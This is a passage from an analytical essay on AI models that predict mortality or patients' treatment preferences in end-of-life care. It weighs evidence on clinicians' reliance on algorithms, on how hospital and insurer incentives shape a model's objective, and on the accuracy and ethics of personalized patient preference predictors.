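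Palliative care staff gave advice more weight when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from a colleague. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 staff, mostly in Britain, to estimate patients' chances of surviving two weeks. Participants could revise their estimates after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, but half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a clinician in another profession. On a scale from 0 (no move toward the advice) to 1 (all the way), the average shift was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician. Someone who began at 50% and received advice of 80% would move to about 63% with the algorithm and 59% with the clinician.

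The gap is modest, and the instructions may explain part of it, because the researchers told the algorithm group that the tool had proved as accurate as a doctor or nurse. Even so, the participants were specialists in care of the dying, and the gap did not vary with their years of experience.

Neither experiment shows what clinicians do when a mortality forecast is badly wrong. The closest evidence comes from breast imaging. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The designers reply that a wrong mammogram reading can miss a cancer, whereas a wrong mortality flag leads to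 an unnecessary conversation with the patient. This is a good reply as long as the flag leads to nothing more than that conversation.

Clinicians also have little to check a model's flag against. *Ethical Issues May Surround Clinician Use of AI in Cancer Care*, in Oncology Nursing News, describes a survey of US oncologists in which only 27.9% felt confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. Clinicians' own impressions often conflict. In *Identification of Dutch hospital inpatients with possible palliative care needs*, nurses and physicians gave different answers to the surprise question for 21% of patients.

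### What clinicians hope for and fear

The clinicians in the ALERT interviews mostly liked the idea of an alert. They hoped it would lead to earlier conversations and help the team give patients a consistent message. A nurse practitioner recalled a man with a very limited prognosis from cancer whose vascular surgeon wanted to amputate because of a bone infection. The nurse practitioner thought an alert might have led the surgeon to call the oncologist first, and that a clinician who found it irrelevant could dismiss it. A social worker said that many Chinese immigrant patients wanted a definite number so they could prepare their funerals and speak to relatives. But one oncologist wanted evidence of the tool's accuracy before changing any decisions, and others worried that it would miss the effects of new treatments.

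Emergency staff in Sweden were more fearful. Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, interviewed 18 managers, doctors and nurses about a program that predicts unexpected death within 30 days of a visit. One participant compared using it to giving the patient "a death sentence", because staff would say that the system had predicted the patient would die soon and then not bother to treat them. Another imagined doctors withholding measures that might have prolonged a patient's life because the system rated her as very sick, even though she looked healthy. Participants also doubted that a crowded emergency department had enough staff to make use of the predictions.

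The Penn designers can answer that their reminder is meant to start a conversation and doesn't tell anyone to withhold treatment. Some of the Swedish staff gave reasons that support the designers. They said that patients near death rarely get to make their own decisions now, and that staff sometimes do too much because they want to do good. But in the "death sentence" example, staff conclude that treatment should stop even though the program doesn't instruct them to stop it. A hospital can't rule this out just by labeling a flag as a prompt to talk.

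A similar slip appears in interviews with 18 trainee family doctors in Canada. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) asked them about a hypothetical tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The trainees were receptive, though they would take its output with a "grain of salt", and they insisted that its use should be patient-driven. One said that whether to know had to be the patient's choice, and another feared that a countdown would spoil the time that remained. But a third said that if the AI gave a patient six months, "we would be changing into palliative care", and mentioned asking about the patient's wishes only after the forecast had already set the direction of care. A fourth said that even knowing the date of death would not change how they practiced.

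Postill and colleagues recommend that such models run only when a clinician asks for them. This would give clinicians more control, but it would remove much of the benefit the Penn team hoped for, because a doctor who wrongly thinks a patient has years to live has no reason to run the model.

All three groups were talking about tools they had not yet used, so their answers show what they expected, not what they would do. Doctors who have used a real system may object less. In *Community Oncologists have a Favorable View of Algorithm-Based Default Palliative Care Referrals*, a study attached to a trial, oncologists said that automatic referrals, which they could cancel, were helpful and unintrusive.

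### Clinicians' own interests

Patients depend on clinicians to raise the subject, but clinicians have their own reasons to raise or avoid it. The conversation takes time and can be painful. A social worker in the ALERT study said that some oncologists come to love a patient and then find it much harder to tell the patient that treatment is over. One oncologist said that "you never want to take away hope", and another did not want to disturb the peacefulness that often comes as patients weaken.

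These feelings may protect a patient who would rather not hear a forecast, or they may mainly spare the doctor. The only way to tell which is to ask the patient. The designers reply that a well-run conversation doesn't have to destroy hope. Manz and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a program built around the same conversation guide reduced anxiety and depression among cancer patients.

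A score can also make clinicians' work easier. One Swedish participant expected to feel more certain and to "dare to say the difficult things". That could help the patient, but it could also let a doctor hand responsibility for bad news to a computer.

Money can also push a doctor toward more treatment or less, because a practice can lose or gain income when a patient stops chemotherapy, depending on its contracts. Pay is not among the themes reported from the ALERT, Swedish or Canadian interviews, but people seldom volunteer that it affects their judgement, so its absence is weak evidence either way. The Penn data don't resolve the question either, because a doctor who gives chemotherapy in a patient's last two weeks may be influenced by income, hoping for a response or doing what the patient asked.

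The designers can reply, with good reason, that these interests existed before the model, and that most of them favor delaying the conversation, while a reminder encourages it. But the designers chose which way to influence doctors. Penn reminded doctors to talk to patients who might die soon, but didn't remind them to check whether a patient with a good outlook had given up on treatment too early.

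### What happens in the conversation

Penn's researchers counted a conversation when a clinician filled in the right template in the patient's record. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology* notes that nobody recorded the audio, so the clinicians' wording can't be checked. This gap is common. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudges to clinicians and found that the nudges increased documented discussions. Only two of the studies measured the quality of the communication, and it improved in both.

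Recording a patient's wishes also does not guarantee that anyone follows them. Manz and colleagues call the conversations a surrogate for care that matches patients' goals, and they acknowledge that the earlier trial of the conversation guide did not show that the guide improved such care.

Some clinicians seem to hope for a particular answer. CHIBE's *AJMC ASCO Spotlight with Ravi B. Parikh, MD, MPP* reports Parikh's view that the talks must happen in community clinics if they are to lead to hospice referrals or to fewer "costly, toxic late treatments that won't work". A gastrointestinal oncologist in the ALERT study wanted the prediction to help explain to families why not offering chemotherapy was reasonable. In that case the doctor has already decided and uses the conversation to justify the decision.

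The designers could say that honest advice isn't steering, and they would be right about a toxic treatment with no chance of working, which serves nobody's goals. But some patients would accept a hard month of chemotherapy for a small chance of living longer, and a doctor who is hoping for a hospice referral may describe that chance differently from one who isn't.

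## The view that the deploying institution sets the objective

On this view, the deploying institution sets the model's effective objective because it buys the model, configures it and rewards the staff who use it. Before a doctor sees a flagged patient's name, other people, most of whom work for the hospital, health system or insurer that deployed the model, have chosen what it predicts, how high the risk must be to flag a patient and what should happen next. Patients can still refuse, but only after the institution has decided what to offer them.

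Char, Shah and Magnus (2018) warned early, in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, that designers might teach a system to guide clinicians toward actions that raise a hospital's quality scores without improving care. Designers might also program it to increase profits for whoever made or bought it, without the clinicians knowing. They noted that the people who build and buy these systems are unlikely to be the ones caring for patients at the bedside. In Stanford Medicine's *Researchers say use of AI in medicine raises ethical questions* (2018), Magnus also asked what would happen if treatment decisions came to depend on a patient's insurance. These were warnings about what designers and hospitals might be tempted to do, and Char and colleagues gave no example of a hospital doing it.

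### Principals, agents and gaps

In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent. Problems arise when the agent has other goals and the principal can't see everything the agent does. A hospital involves several such relationships. The patient relies on the doctor, the hospital employs the doctor, an insurer pays the hospital, and the hospital delegates some of its work to a model. Anyone who calls the model "aligned" therefore has to specify whose goals it serves.

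Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, a man builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarizing them politically and leaves it running. The model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The same would be true of a mortality model that helped a hospital achieve its goal of providing fewer months of expensive end-of-life treatment, if some patients had wanted those months.

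The two differ in their externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and get no compensation. This definition gives a lot of weight to the patient's agreement. The hospital's savings impose no externality on a patient who understands the options and chooses hospice, but they do impose one if staff steer the patient or never ask.

Letting the institution set the objective can go wrong even when the institution isn't greedy. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that even an altruistic operator becomes a dictator when it is mistaken about what people want. A palliative care team that sincerely believes dying patients want less treatment could impose that goal on the ones who want more. People also agree on only some of the relevant choices, and the operator ends up making the rest. Almost everyone would say that a hospital must not force hospice on a patient who refuses it,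 but they may not agree on how many needless end-of-life conversations are acceptable for each timely one.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the objectives people write for AI systems are incomplete for reasons similar to those that prevent any contract from covering every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. The objective "predict death within a year" is incomplete in the same way, because it leaves open what anyone should do for the patient.

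Someone needs the authority to fill such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to carry out the decision. A doctor may have the right to hold a long family meeting, but the hospital controls the schedule. The patient has the right to go home, but may need a home hospice service with room.

### When cost stood in for need

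An institution's incentives can influence a model's objective as soon as the institution selects a problem. Stanford's program began after its leaders noticed more hospital deaths than expected. Leaders who had started from complaints about untreated pain might have asked for a different model or hired more palliative care doctors. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions often use predictions to ration a scarce resource when providing more of it might do more good.

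How insurers pay may affect how much hospitals use prediction. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* counted how many of seven predictive uses each of about 1,600 hospitals reported. Hospitals in value-based care, where payment depends partly on results or savings, reported 0.2 more uses than other hospitals after adjustment for size, ownership and other features. For-profit hospitals reported 2.1 fewer than government ones. Neither figure is specific to mortality models. The first difference is small, and the second doesn't fit a simple explanation in which profit drives adoption.

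An institution's goal can also enter a model through its training target. The clearest case involves medical costs rather than deaths. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that a large academic hospital used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient would cost.

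The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they got lower scores than equally sick White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

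Doctors corrected little of this. Of the enrolled patients, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest of them would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors weren't solely responsible. Still, the result counts against the expectation that clinicians' discretion will undo an earlier choice.

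The case only partly supports the institutional view. Obermeyer and colleagues thought the maker's choice of target was reasonable, since one aim of the program was to reduce costs. Liu and colleagues add that hospitals collect much of their data for billing, which makes cost easy to predict. But nobody seems to have wanted the racial gap. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, its staff confirmed the finding on 3.7 million patients and helped test a target that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 84%. The institution's incentives had helped shape the target, but evidence about patients persuaded the maker to start changing it. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, recommends stating what an ideal algorithm would predict before working with the data, which would make it easier to notice substitutions such as cost for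 health.

Some developers want a model's target to depend on the payment contract. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose that systems learn from clinicians' overrides. They write the true value of an action as R\*(s, a, c), where s is the patient's condition, a is the action and c is the contract. Suppose software recommends a heart failure drug and a primary care clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. The referral makes financial sense under fee-for-service, because it produces billable visits, but not under a contract that rewards quick results. The system should therefore interpret the same override differently under each contract.

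Singh and colleagues work at a company, Altitude, and developed the idea under contracts that pay for outcomes. They think these contracts bring the system closer to the patient's interests. That is plausible for heart failure, where most patients want to stay out of the hospital, but less so near death, when a contract may reward fewer admissions and the patient may want another. Singh and colleagues have not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions.

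### From the threshold to the budget

A contract can also change the threshold, even when the model and the patients stay the same. The 28% break-even point in Jung and colleagues' figures assumes that one payer bears the $3,324 cost of a consultation and keeps all of the $11,796 that a well-chosen one saves. If a hospital pays for the consultation but keeps only half of the savings, it gets back $5,898 for each well-chosen patient and breaks even at 3,324 / 5,898, or 56%. A hospital that only loses revenue when patients use less care doesn't break even at any threshold.

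Hospitals also choose who receives the score. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study conducted with lawyers about a medical translation tool, found that hospitals determine a tool's approved uses, required training and consent procedures. A list of high-risk patients prompts a consultation if it goes to a palliative care doctor, but it might prompt questions about discharge if it goes to the staff who manage beds.

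For the action, Liu and colleagues contrast two rules. Let X be what the institution knows about a person, Y(0) the outcome without the action and Y(1) the outcome with it. With t as the threshold, and E meaning the expected value, the institution can act on risk:

E[Y(0) | X] > t

or on benefit:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

Hospitals that flag patients by their chance of dying are using the risk rule, even though the patient most likely to die may not be the one a conversation would help most. The benefit rule would fix that by flagging patients according to how much a conversation would improve an outcome, Y, but someone would still have to choose Y. If Y is money saved, the rule selects the patients whose conversations save the most, and they may be quite different from the patients it would select if Y were whether patients got the care they asked for.

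The success measure can distort behavior even when everyone agrees on the goal. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, treat a payer or regulator as the principal and the hospital as its agent. They cite research on New York's publication of death rates after surgery, which gave hospitals a reason to operate on healthier patients and led to much worse outcomes for severely ill ones. In an invented example, surgery raises a fairly healthy patient's chance of survival from 97% to 98%, and a very sick patient's from 20% to 60%. Operating on the healthier patient gives the hospital a lower death rate, even though the sicker patient would benefit far more.

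| Hospital operates on | Average survival after surgery | Average gain (points) | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier patient only | 98% | 1 | 1 |
| Sicker patient only | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 79% | 20.5 | 41 |

If a regulator rewards average survival, the hospital has a reason to turn away the sicker patient. If it rewards average gain, the hospital has a reason to turn away the healthier patient, who would also benefit. Only rewarding total gain gives the hospital a reason to treat both. Wang and colleagues prove that rewarding total gain produces the best choices if the regulator can estimate how patients would have done without treatment. The hospital can still have a reason to make worse choices if it knows more about its patients than the regulator does.

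A hospital whose rating depends on deaths inside the building has a reason to count every discharge to hospice as a success, whether or not the patient wanted to go. Counting conversations has a different drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result from economics that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test. A hospital can easily count documented conversations but can't easily measure how well the doctor listened, so a modest target for conversations may work better than a strict one.

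*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulated providers under both financial and quality pressure. The providers' measured performance was negatively correlated with patients' true health, at −0.45 with no bonus pool and −0.84 with the largest one. The simulation shows that stronger incentives can make a bad measure worse, but not how often this happens in real hospitals.

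Finally, the institution decides whether to keep the tool. In *Health Care Professionals and Data Scientists' Perspectives on a Machine Learning System*, an interview study about heart failure, a data scientist imagined a model that halved hospitalizations. Hospitals in Portugal get paid for the patients they admit, so a hospital might think the model was very good but still lose money by using it. This was one person's hypothetical, but a hospital could drop a tool for this reason even if no one disputed that it helped patients.

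### Why better information may change little

Ercole (2026), in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, uses game theory to argue that tools which don't change incentives usually don't change how the whole system behaves. For example, a hospital ward that reveals a free bed gets another patient and more work, so it can avoid the work by hiding the bed while patients wait elsewhere.

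Suppose that revealing a bed adds 5 units of work for a ward and hiding it adds 2. If the other wards are hiding theirs, one honest ward barely improves the flow of patients. Every ward therefore hides its beds, and none gains by changing alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Software that saves each ward one unit of work whether it reveals or hides a bed reduces these figures to 4 and 1, so the wards still hide beds. Software that detects hidden beds can change this only if the expected penalty is greater than the 3 units saved by hiding. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 15. The hospital can instead promise extra staff to any ward that reveals a bed, which would bring the burden of revealing below 2. Ercole argues that only this last kind of change, which redistributes the burden or risk, can reliably alter what wards do.

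A mortality flag mostly supplies information. The doctor still has to find time for an uncomfortable conversation, so Ercole's argument implies that most doctors will carry on as before. At Penn, most encounters with high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation after the reminders began, but the rate of recorded conversations roughly quadrupled, apparently without any change in pay. Ercole allows for marginal changes, and Penn's emails comparing doctors with their colleagues may have worked a little like a penalty.

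The analogy is loose because revealing an available bed does little good unless other wards do the same, whereas one doctor's conversation can help a patient whatever other doctors do. The paper also has no data. Its most useful implication is that a hospital that badly wanted these conversations would pay for the time they take. A hospital's spending on them is therefore probably better evidence of its objective than which model it bought.

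### Objections

Someone who stands to gain from a decision didn't necessarily make it for that reason. Staff at Mass General Brigham estimated how much extra hospice referrals would save, but hospitals estimate the cost of many things they do for other reasons. Defenders of the institutional view can make their case without proving intent, but they need to show that the incentive affects what happens to patients. If a hospital would profit from less treatment and its flagged patients still get whatever treatment they ask for, the incentive isn't determining the outcome.

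A hospital also contains groups with different goals. The finance office may want fewer long stays, the surgeons more operations and the palliative care team more time with each patient. Korinek and Balwit call an organization an agent when it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, and for a hospital that is only sometimes useful. "The hospital's objective" may just be the goal of whichever group prevailed in the most recent disagreement.

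Staff can also block what the institution chose. *Recognising dying* describes Palliative Connect, a study in which a mortality model triggered palliative care consultations for hospital inpatients. The patients' teams accepted only 57% of the triggered consultations, though consultations still rose by 74%. Liu and colleagues describe a starker case from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomized whether judges saw a risk score for each defendant. Seeing the score made almost no difference to the judges' decisions overall.

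Professional duty and law also limit the institution. A person hired to carry boxes walks around a vase because of rules that aren't in the contract, and a doctor's duty to the patient can fill gaps in the same way. Char and colleagues worry that this duty weakens as the patient's main relationship shifts from a doctor to a health system. The threat of lawsuits gives hospitals some reason to care about that duty. One lawyer in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* said of an injured patient, "They're going to sue the hospital, they're going to sue the doctor".

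Liability can also backfire. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that holding doctors responsible for a tool's unequal performance can lead them to stop using it for the patients the law was meant to protect. The law probably protects patients most at the end of the process, when they can refuse hospice. A patient seems very unlikely to sue because the hospital set its threshold at 25% instead of 40%.

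The most serious difficulty for the institutional view is that what is good for patients often saves money too. Home hospice for the 79-year-old at Stanford may well have cost less than a long hospital stay. If a program reached only people like him, it would both save money and serve patients, and no one could tell from its accounts which of the two its leaders cared about.

### What would count as evidence

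Lower spending and fewer hospital deaths therefore can't show whose objective the model serves. Better evidence would come from cases where following a patient's wishes costs the institution money, or from times when the institution's incentives changed.

Evidence for the institutional view would include a hospital moving its threshold soon after signing a new contract, without having learned anything new about its patients. It would also include a hospital keeping a tool that saved money but left patients no more likely to get the care they asked for, or dropping one that made them more likely to get that care but saved no money. Staffing could also be evidence, for example if a hospital paid people to arrange hospice but nobody to help the patients who, once asked, want a second opinion or an experimental drug.

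Any of three findings would count against the view. The hospital might count cases as successes when patients asked for more treatment after the conversation and received it. It might keep a program running after a new contract turned it from a financial gain into a loss. Or patients and clinicians might have set a threshold over the finance office's objections.

Researchers could also compare flagged patients under fee-for-service with those under a shared-savings contract in the same hospital. Similar care for both groups would suggest that payment didn't influence decisions about individual patients. The hospital's finances could still influence care, though, because hospitals may set one policy for everyone based on their overall mix of contracts. A better test would be to study a hospital that moved most of its patients from one kind of contract to the other within a year or two, provided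 that it had recorded what patients wanted before and after the change.

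## The view that models should predict what patients want

The first two views assume that the model predicts death. A third group, mostly bioethicists, would train a model to predict which treatment a patient would choose. Its mistakes would then be about the patient's wishes. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical program, CareDecider, that would estimate a patient's utilities from other patients' past decisions and the patient's own answers to questions. A doctor could look up the result, much as doctors now look up a risk of death.

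Such a program would matter most for patients who can't speak for themselves. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 47.4% of hospital patients aged 65 and over needed help from a surrogate, usually a relative, to make decisions within 48 hours of admission. Surrogates are supposed to use "substituted judgment", choosing what the patient would choose if able.

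Knowing what a patient would want can be very hard. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old married woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

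### How well relatives and doctors predict

Researchers test surrogates by asking people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness and asking their relatives to guess the answers. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler summarize their 2006 review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. Several studies found that doctors did worse than relatives.

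Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about imagined brain disease, reports a median surrogate accuracy of 71%. However, one small study in that review found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate.

Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. In one scenario, 96% of surrogates correctly guessed whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug, but 97.5% of patients wanted it, so answering "yes" every time would have been slightly more accurate. Across four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was never above 0.18.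 A computer program could also score well by predicting the most common answer for everyone, without being able to tell which patients wanted something different.

In practice, many surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave the patient's well-being more weight than the patient's preferences. A better prediction wouldn't change the decisions of surrogates who think their job is to do what is best for the patient.

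### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a very simple predictor. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. The researchers applied this rule to everyone in the scenarios that had enough data. The rule used no information about the individual patient, but it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades. These scenarios were probably easier than average, and many gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to treat words like "unlikely" as meaning a poor chance.

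In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter the patient's characteristics and medical situation, and the model would estimate the chance that the patient would want a given treatment.

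Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first version that uses machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, a second on information that a hospital record would probably contain, and a third on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

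Comparing the models with partners in the same sample is fairer than comparing them with the 68% from the review, which covered different questions. But the comparison with partners used only one question, and the people who answered it weren't facing the decision. The models are also wrong for about three in ten people, which is a lot when a mistake could be fatal.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

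Earp and colleagues want to base the prediction on the individual. Their personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, would start from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers would then fine-tune it (train it further) on text by or about one patient. That text might include emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions, answers to a questionnaire, or choices in a game about trading one outcome against another. After the patient lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. Developers could give medical material more weight by training the model on it more times.

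The P4 would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how they would want others to make the decision. In S's case, it might predict that she would probably have wanted to continue, even if most women like her would not.

Nobody has finished building a personalised patient preference predictor. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply to their critics and say they are working on a prototype. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* reported in October 2025 that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate.

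Earp and colleagues' main evidence that models could predict what patients want comes from outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and used the interviews to make language models imitate them. The imitations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the models got right. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, an imitation that does 85% as well gets 68% right, the same as surrogates in the 2006 review.

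Tests of whether models can predict patients' medical choices have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated 50 patients based on real patients' answers. They gave 28 of each simulated patient's choices between cancer treatments to GPT-4, which then predicted 20 further choices with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than a coin toss.

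*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's choices about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices got 82% right when people had to pick someone. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) showed three models 100 of his own decisions about which patient to see first. One model's choices then matched his more often and the other two models' choices matched less often, but the results varied so much between runs that these changes may mean little.

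These were older models, and newer ones may do better. The kidney study also gives some support to Earp and colleagues, who propose training the model on the person's data instead of just showing it examples. Training worked in that study, but the participants were choosing between strangers, and those choices may be easier to predict than what someone wants for their own death.

### Wishes that change

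People's wishes can change once they are ill. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025) gives the example of a young person who says life wouldn't be worth living without legs, and notes that some people with severe spinal injuries report a better quality of life a year after the injury than before it. Wishes can also change before people fall ill. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a program to make care decisions for them, and nine changed at least one of their stated preferences over five scenarios.

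*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. If 30% of answers to a yes-or-no question flipped at random between the survey and the illness, a predictor that matched 70% of the survey answers would match only 58% of the answers during the illness (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Defenders reply that relatives' memories of old conversations and advance directives signed years ago have the same problem. That is true, and a P4 could at least use messages from the patient's last few weeks. But a relative who was there during those weeks may have noticed a change that the patient never wrote down. Nobody can ask the patient whether the prediction is right, so researchers can at best compare predictions with what patients say shortly before losing capacity or after regaining it.

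### Statistics and reasons

Critics of the original predictor, including Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, object that it treats a patient as a member of a group. Even if 90% of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics, that statistic isn't the patient's reason for refusing them. On this view, respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding for reasons the patient would recognize as their own.

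The P4 is meant to answer this objection, since it learns from the patient's own words. Earp and colleagues also think the objection relies on too high a standard. If a daughter knows her father would refuse a ventilator, doctors will generally follow her account even if she can't explain his reasons.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that personalizing the model doesn't solve the problem. If the patient wrote something relevant, the family and doctors should read it themselves, with its date and context, so they can tell whether it was a joke. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model falls back on patterns in the general population. It might, for example, link ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support. The answer would still sound like the patient, which could mislead a grieving family. Marchegiani would instead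 build a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and quotes them word for word.

This argument is strong when the evidence is one clear statement. Earp and colleagues' example of a reason that might appear in a P4's output is an email in which a man says he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, and a search tool could find that email too. The argument is weaker when a patient left hundreds of weak, conflicting clues. A family would struggle to weigh them all, and a model might do it better, but no one has yet shown that it would.

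Earp and colleagues also accept a critic's point that the P4 should predict what fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would choose something else. Their example is someone who would refuse an intravenous drug only because of a morbid fear of needles. The example is persuasive, but applying the point means someone has to decide which of a patient's choices to set aside. A doctor might see a wish for one more round of chemotherapy as a deep commitment or as the result of a passing fear.

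### Choices the hospital has already shaped

A model trained on hospital records may learn what the hospital usually does rather than what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that records capture institutional perspectives and often leave out the wishes of marginalized patients. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which recorded orders matched patients' stated preferences 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about what most of the patients wanted.

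Developers can avoid much of this by training on what people say in surveys or interviews, as the Swiss team did. But what people say also depends on how hospitals have treated them. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of long-standing mistrust. Howard and colleagues note that some patients ask for aggressive treatment because they doubt that staff will otherwise do everything possible. A predictor that reproduces this pattern perpetuates the effects of past mistreatment, but correcting for it seems worse because that overrides what the patients asked for, and their suspicion may be justified.

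### What happens to the family

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Of these, 21 said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate about what patients want. Several thought it would give them a starting point or make them feel less alone. Acting as a surrogate can be distressing. In one study that Howard and colleagues cite, a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

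But 24 of the 26 thought the surrogate should decide whether to use it. In earlier research, however, most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what the patient wants.

Nearly everyone who proposes a predictor says it should advise families, not replace them. Even then, a wife who disagrees with a model trained on her husband's emails may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that they could choose not to see the prediction. They also think a disagreement could help a relative notice that money or grief is affecting their judgement. But a disagreement might also keep a relative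 who was right from speaking up.

### Asking about ends or means

The questions that developers ask also affect what a predictor learns. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) criticizes US transplant officials for asking the public, patients and doctors to compare the features that go into a patient's priority score for an organ. Anagnostides and colleagues think people should say which goals they value, and computers should work out how to reach them, including how much weight to give each feature. Hardly anyone can foresee what a given weight will do to thousands of patients over many years.

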